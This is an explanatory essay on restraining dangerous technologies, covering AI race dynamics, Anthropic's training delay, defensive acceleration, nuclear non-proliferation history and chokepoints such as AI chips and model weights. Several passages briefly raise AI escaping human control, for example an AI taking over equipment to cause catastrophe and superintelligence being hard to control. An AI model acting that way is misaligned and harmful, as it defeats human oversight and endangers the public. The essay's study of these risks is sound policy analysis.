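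In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, and that it is better to make those threats predictable. The original proposal includes clear warnings about how each side would escalate, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. This is a reasonable case for making a confrontation that may happen anyway less dangerous, but a much weaker one for relying on MAIM to prevent the development of dangerous AI, since a state might act too late or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

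### What one company's restraint buys

A company can slow down and hope its rivals follow, rather than threaten them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

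The delay did much less to slow AI as a whole. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models' abilities.

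| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

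The estimates are for different milestones, and they could share the same errors because they come from closely related work. But they suggest that a lasting limit would achieve far more than a single pause. Waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Better security for Anthropic's own model is useful even if no other company follows, so days of delay are not the only measure of what Anthropic gained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some support. OpenAI announced a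 similar programme a month after Anthropic gave outside evaluators employee-like access.

Such practices spread more easily when they attract staff and require little sacrifice. A company that delays for a long time loses its lead, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay is real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

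### Is the race overstated?

Some critics think governments and companies exaggerate the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, it isn't clear that the country that built it would still control it.

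In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that countries are competing but denies that abandoning safety rules helps them win. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained through weaker rules may soon vanish. Abiri adds that companies benefit from the idea that deregulation helps a country win, because it gives them a patriotic reason to oppose regulation. But rapid catching-up also limits what restraint can achieve, since others may soon reach the point where a company or country chose to slow down.

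*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in a country's own interest. The risks of racing can change a state's best choice. In the weapons race, suppose each state that builds adds an independent 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with 0. If the rival refrains, building now has an expected payoff of 2.8, less than the 3 from refraining, so neither state has a reason to start. But if the rival builds, refraining yields 0.7 and building yields 0.98, so each state builds if it expects the other to. A false belief that the rival is racing could therefore start a race that neither side wants. Evidence that the rival is holding back could prevent it, but only if both sides take the risk of disaster seriously.

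## Defence without a central authority

People who don't fear retaliation can still fail if their targets are hard to hurt. A virus spreads slowly in a city where filters clean the air, and a hacker can't break into software that has no flaws. Some opponents of a world police therefore want to give everyone better protection rather than control who may hold dangerous technologies. Whether this can work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

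### Active shields

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected nanotechnology to produce tiny machines that could copy themselves. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he warned that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". A defence would have to be in place beforehand, because a few days would be too short to invent one. Drexler suggested an "active shield" of tiny machines that would destroy the dangerous ones, much as white blood cells destroy germs.

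Peterson, Miller and Duettmann developed the proposal at the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Drexler helped to found, and described it in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They thought the most advanced nanotechnology was still decades away. Their shield would consist of machines that watched one another as well as possible attackers, and anyone could inspect its design. The machines would reveal what they had recorded only if it met criteria agreed in advance. ThinThread, a surveillance system at the US National Security Agency, was an early experiment with this kind of monitoring. It kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

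A finished shield would be less decentralized than it sounds. Peterson and colleagues say it would have an effective monopoly of force. No government would command it, but everyone would live under the rules it enforced, as they would under a world police.

The shield would also be dangerous to build. Engineers could simulate these machines long before they could make them, which would give them time to design both a shield and weapons. The first state able to build the machines might attack before its rivals had any protection, and rivals who feared this might attack even earlier. Peterson and colleagues would like all parties to deploy the shield at the same time, but admit that they see no simple way to avoid this danger. Simultaneous deployment would require rivals to agree, which is hard in an arms race.

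### d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies similar thinking to nearer-term technologies. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restates a philosophy he introduced in 2023. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided they don't give more power to a central authority.

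Buterin would rather make killing harder than rely on a sovereign, which Hobbes thought people needed because even the weakest could kill the strongest. Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he thinks a war of all against all is likely to end in rule by the strongest. He adds that central authorities are often dangerous themselves. His examples are the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air, and government-funded virus research that may have started the pandemic, though the virus's origin is still disputed.

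The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. As stopgaps, he proposed legal liability and, if that is not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. This scheme would create a central authority with one narrow power, much like the one Hayek wanted. Buterin doubts it would work for long, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

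### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should prepare society to withstand the misuse of AI rather than try to limit powerful AI to a few people or organisations. They call the first approach resilience and the second non-proliferation.

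One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. An AI model cannot distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's, so refusing such requests blocks many honest users and complying helps some criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work no matter who or what wrote the email.

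Narayanan and Kapoor also consider non-proliferation brittle. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a single leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat the controls, leaving a government that had relied on them with few other defences. Restrictions also make more people depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one exposes all its users at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

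They concede that some of their measures, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They regard that danger as speculative and would proceed cautiously, ready to change course. Anyone who considers the danger likely has much less reason to support these measures.

Their proposals for biology are also less permissive than their general argument suggests. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which is also non-proliferation, but of pathogens rather than AI.

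### What defence has to achieve

Defence can replace control only if it is affordable, arrives in time and protects even the weakest target whose loss would be catastrophic.

Defence can be affordable even when it costs more than the attacks it stops, because defenders usually have far more money than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people want to attack and have $10,000 each, or $100 million in total. If stopping them costs 100 times what they spend, defence costs $10 billion, or $1.25 for each person in the world. If it costs 100,000 times as much, the total is $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's yearly output. Whether defence is affordable therefore depends on the number of attackers as well as the technology.

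An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average, so several partial defences can together be enough to stop it. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, most buildings filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak disappears within two months.

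To see why this might work, suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average number of people each case infects falls to 0.6. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would then lead to about 1,500 more before it ended. Without filters, the average would be 1.2 and the epidemic would keep growing. The same measures would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, because if each person would normally infect 15 others, the average would still be 3.

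In the successful case, the outbreak ends even though 40% of people do nothing. Containing a deadly virus in laboratories is a weakest-link good, because it depends on the least secure laboratory. Once the virus has escaped, average behaviour matters more. However, people who refuse to take part may live close together and keep a local outbreak going.

Vaccines are a more powerful defence, but they take time. The first Covid vaccines approved in Western countries took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Buterin hopes to have instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. If a new virus had infected 100 people and the total kept doubling every four days, it would reach 18,000 after 30 days and 3.4 billion after 100 days. If filters and masks stretched the doubling time to ten days, the total after 100 days would be about 100,000. Filters are valuable partly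 because they work against viruses that nobody has identified yet.

An attacker could make defence harder by releasing a virus in many cities at once or choosing one that spreads before people feel ill. Better detection would help with both, but only if it covered the places the attacker chose.

### Fixing software and proving it safe

Software defenders have a great advantage because they can copy a fix at almost no cost. But an attacker may need only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers fix 90 of them. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 40%. If the developers fix 99, the chance falls to 5%. A tool that finds flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once developers have used it to fix nearly all the flaws.

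In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think automated tools for finding software flaws have historically favoured defenders. For years, these tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive, partly because developers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

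A more ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that a program meets its security requirements. Peterson and colleagues' best example is seL4, a small operating system core that has such a proof. It survived a simulated attack by expert hackers that, they say, no other software had withstood. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, because even a superintelligent AI cannot exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But it assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and a manufacturer could have hidden a back door in the chip.

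Better technology alone will not make the world's computers secure. Peterson and colleagues note that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that replacing existing systems would mean rebuilding an industry worth trillions of dollars. They report that a security mechanism is unlikely to spread widely if it raises costs by even 3%. Small companies neglect security because attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time these companies have grown, they depend on insecure software. The paper suggests replacing this software gradually, much as cities require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes during other renovations.

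Buterin would make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would push rich companies to protect themselves quickly. But a small clinic can lose no more than it owns, however much damage its computers do to other people, so many of the weakest targets would need a subsidy to do the same.

### Attack and defence in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These findings show that attackers benefit from AI, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how much defenders benefit. The report describes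 an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose the wrong measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait.

AI agents were also improving quickly at programming. By February, according to Bengio and colleagues, they could reliably complete some tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This helps both people who fix software flaws and people who exploit them. But an attacker can use a new model immediately, while organizations usually adopt new technology slowly.

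Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition either. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, they warn that AI might upset the offence-defence balance again, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They consider existing efforts, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. They want experts to use AI to test these organizations' defences as well as those of technology companies, and they want rewards for people who report flaws.

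Even a free fix takes time to reach everyone. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs a million websites, and 99% of the sites install the fix within five days. That would be a fast response, but attackers could keep looking for the 10,000 sites still vulnerable. This risk would be bearable if each breach harmed only the site breached, but not if one of the sites controlled a power grid.

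### Who organizes the defence

Much of this protection benefits people who don't pay for it, so everyone has a reason to leave the cost to others. Buterin has tried to solve this with quadratic funding, in which a central pot of money tops up small donations. If donors give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under this formula, a project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This favours projects that help many people, but Buterin acknowledges that it can also become a popularity contest, in which well-known apps attract donors and the obscure software they depend on gets very little. His newer scheme asks jurors to compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and uses AI to extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. This might work for open-source software, but filtering the air in every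 school would probably require tax money.

People can also share the work by agreement. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that manage a shared resource without a ruler or private owners. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the money. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. If someone took a good spot out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would find them there.

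These communities avoided the trap that ruined the lake in Scott Alexander's story of a thousand fish farms. Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements generally met eight conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in proportion to what they get.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
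- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments let the users make their own rules.
- Larger resources have several layers of organization, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Ostrom's conditions can help defenders cooperate. A group of hospitals that share warnings about cyberattacks could meet most of them, since the hospitals deal with one another for years, can see who contributes, and can exclude a member that never does. But the conditions can't restrain attackers. Ostrom's smaller cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource and expected to keep using it. Someone planning a massacre doesn't belong to such a group, and a small penalty for a first offence is useless if that offence kills millions.

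National resilience also needs a capable government. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators instead of one, but in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they admit that this is difficult in the United States. It would require Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get help to schools, hospitals and power companies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often do it alone. They think this helps explain why governments have neglected resilience.

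### Attacks with no affordable defence

Some weapons may be too destructive for these defences to work. If anyone could make an atomic bomb at home, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, a city could not protect itself against a bomb built inside it. People could leave the cities and spread out across the countryside, but that would destroy much of what they were trying to protect. Defence against Drexler's self-copying machines would be less hopeless, but only if the shield existed before the machines were first released. In such cases, it is much better to stop people from acquiring the weapon.

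Supporters of resilience reply that such bans also hinder defenders. Security researchers need AI that is good at finding flaws. If models refuse to look for them, researchers lose that help, but criminals and hostile states can still train their own models.

How much this matters depends on how well the ban works. Suppose a network has three independent layers of defence, each stopping 60% of the attacks that reach it. A ban would prevent some attacks, but it would also take good AI tools away from defenders, so each layer would stop only 40%.

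| | Planned attacks the ban prevents | Attacks each layer stops | Planned attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | None | 60% | 6.4% |
| Leaky ban | 50% | 40% | 10.8% |
| Tight ban | 90% | 40% | 2.2% |

In this example, a ban makes people safer only if it prevents more than about 70% of attacks. A ban that did not restrict the defenders' tools would help even if it prevented only a few attacks.

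The reply therefore applies to AI much more than to atomic bombs. Nobody needs an atomic bomb to treat burns or build a shelter, so forbidding private bombs does not hinder these defenders. Vaccine research falls in between, because some of it requires dangerous viruses, but only a few laboratories need to work with them.

Defenders could also get access to AI models first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access may help in the short run. But they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the most capable ones. A three-month head start would be enough for a company that fixes flaws within days, but little help to a school that takes a year to update its software.

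## Keeping materials and knowledge in few hands

A city has no practical defence against an atomic bomb already built inside it, so governments have tried to keep the means of making one in few hands. This could work because every bomb-maker needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are a choke point because they are scarce and nothing else can replace them. Whoever guards them doesn't need to know who wants a bomb.

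### How a choke point works

Uranium is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant whose waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235 must process about six tonnes of natural uranium to get those 25 kg at 90% enrichment, and about 6,000 of the simplest centrifuges would need a year to do it. Few states can build such a plant, and a project of that size leaves evidence, including new buildings, orders for imported parts and what employees might tell others.

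Inspectors can also measure what goes into a plant and what comes out, although this works better for small plants than for large ones. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without anyone being sure. That is enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

A warning is useful only if others have time to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months to do the same with the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, so a well-prepared state could finish before the loss is detected. Reactor fuel also provides less warning time than its low enrichment suggests, because enriching uranium to 4%, a typical level for power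 reactors, takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%.

### An international owner

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the US government asked five consultants what to propose to it. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson, a US official, supervised their work, and the plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

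The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) they unanimously rejected relying on it alone. Nuclear fuel and nuclear explosives are made by mostly the same steps, so a country with its own plants could switch to making explosives at any time. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research themselves could not look for methods they had never heard of. Suspicion of one another would also give countries a reason to cheat, even if they had signed the agreement in good faith.

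The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. This would make inspection much easier, because any country running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

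Barnard and colleagues recognized that the scheme depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. If people could get it from clay or iron, control would be vastly harder. Even thorium, another possible fuel, needs uranium to start the process. They thought nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did it in a hydrogen bomb six years later. Uranium remained a choke point only because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

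The Authority would have had no army able to defend its plants. A later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposes spreading the plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and any of them would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Under this plan, a central body would hold and check dangerous technology, but individual nations would have to stop a violator.

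### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted the Soviet Union and the other permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving too little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

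The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's treaty, without a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

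The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune, archived at *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). The plan then stalled in the Security Council. American officials had disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of the steps, according to *international control*, a US government history published by OSTI. The United States was bringing its troops home from Europe and wanted the bomb to balance the Soviet army there.

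Dropping the demand about the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Whatever the UN's voting rules, other countries would have had to go to war with a great power to punish it. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that concludes the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

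### Three treaties

Later treaties left dangerous plants in national hands and relied on inspection, or on nothing at all.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| What inspectors check | Nuclear material in states without the bomb | Destruction of weapons, chemical factories | Nothing |
| Who inspects | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| Result | Nine nuclear states | All declared stocks destroyed, but some cheating | A huge secret Soviet programme |

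The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate about disarmament. All other members accept IAEA inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

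Iraq showed how a member could cheat. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in places it had not declared, including other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in Iraq. They discovered that it had been building calutrons, enrichment machines the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because they were inefficient. Iraq had also begun a crash project to take enough uranium for one bomb from the reactor fuel the inspectors were counting.

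In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their existing inspections. States that do must declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and related research as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a government that is hiding nuclear work can decline it.

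Better detection also doesn't stop a state that is willing to be caught. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two waste sites. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Chemical weapons have a weaker choke point, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit thousands of factories and watch members destroy their weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes, did not give up everything. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in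 2017. Water plants use chlorine to purify drinking water, so no treaty could keep it in few hands. The treaty that the OPCW enforces allows any member to demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the first 25 years.

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty's other members could only have complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had worried about.

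Negotiators drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would expose company secrets without catching cheats. The second argument has some merit. With enough food, one gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would grow to about a tonne in 20 hours, so inspectors would learn almost nothing by weighing a laboratory's stock. They might still have noticed plants as large as the Soviet ones, but a small laboratory would be much easier to hide.

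### Why so few states built the bomb

The nuclear record may make the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it is, because states that never wanted the bomb had little reason not to sign. Suppose 100 states don't want a bomb and all sign, while 20 want one and only ten of those sign. If signing makes no difference and half of each group of ten build a bomb, about 5% of members and 50% of non-members will build one, so the treaty would look very effective. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. Such corrections are never certain, because nobody can observe how much a government wanted a bomb before it signed.

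Alliances explain why several countries went without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes, and they could hardly refuse while they depended on that protection. Sweden gave up its plans partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as the threats on its borders faded and apartheid was ending. Hatz reports Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states.

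The choke point makes these other pressures more effective by slowing a weapons programme. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection during the years it takes to build an enrichment plant, but would have no time to do so if a bomb could be built in a weekend. Knowledge alone did not remove this delay. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold designs and parts to Libya. Libya had plenty of money, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

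### Synthetic DNA, AI chips and model weights

A technology without these physical features will be harder to contain. An AI model's weights, for example, are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| | Few sources? | Easy to see? | Can inspectors count it? | Time to react to a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-grade uranium | Yes | Usually | Yes, with small errors | Days to weeks |
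| Synthetic DNA | No, many firms | No | No, organisms multiply | Short |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | In large numbers | Yes | Probably months |
| Secret AI weights | Yes | No | No, copying is free | Short |
| Published AI weights | No | No | No | None |

Companies that make DNA to order are a useful checkpoint because most biologists buy from them. But a dangerous customer needs only one company that fails to recognize an order. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Better screening would help, as would a law requiring it, but laboratories could bypass the companies by using machines to make their own DNA. Someone who has grown a virus can also grow more without another order, whereas a state that wants more bombs needs more uranium.

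Controlling AI chips is much more like controlling uranium, because all the leading chipmakers depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this dependence on a few companies to create a "pause button" that would prevent the largest training runs. A registry would track chips from the factory to the user, governments would license buyers, and limits built into the chips would stop them from exceeding a set number of calculations. The paper concedes that some of the hardware isn't ready. One of its contributors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

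The largest difficulty is that better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ calculations and each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A developer would need about 3,200 chips to reach the limit in three months, and the data centre housing them would be conspicuous. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. If this continued for four years, 50 chips could do the same work in three months, and they would fit in one room. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to keep lowering the limit. But each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rules, and eventually inspectors would be looking for computers as common as laptops. A chip limit can therefore delay the spread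 of these models, but how long depends on how fast algorithms improve.

Model weights are even harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fit on a portable drive. A company can keep its weights secret, limit which employees can copy them and watch for unusually large transfers, but it may not notice a theft. A thief can then make unlimited copies of the weights, whereas stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves the rest of the stock safe.

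This kind of control no longer works once a company has published a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Access can then be limited only through the hardware needed to run the model, which can be expensive for the largest models but gets cheaper every year. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability in few hands therefore has to act before publication, and so does every other government whose companies could publish a similar model. As with other restrictions on AI tools, this also keeps the tools from defenders.

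### Keeping knowledge secret

Physicists could not have relied on secrecy to keep the bomb from spreading. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published sources, and within three years they had a design that experts thought would work. To build it, they would still have needed plutonium, which is scarce. When a technology needs no scarce material, knowledge may be the only thing that can be restricted.

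In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to keep knowledge of nuclear chain reactions in few hands by asking other physicists not to publish their results, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. American journals later held back papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. According to the historical research that Hatz reviews, Szilard had limited or ambiguous success. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak even if its developers are as secretive as the Manhattan Project.

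A similar dispute began in 2026 over encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster method could endanger anyone whose messages it exposed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies did not consider this an immediate threat, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the weaknesses.

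The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

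The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in their statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her argument. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third group probably could too.

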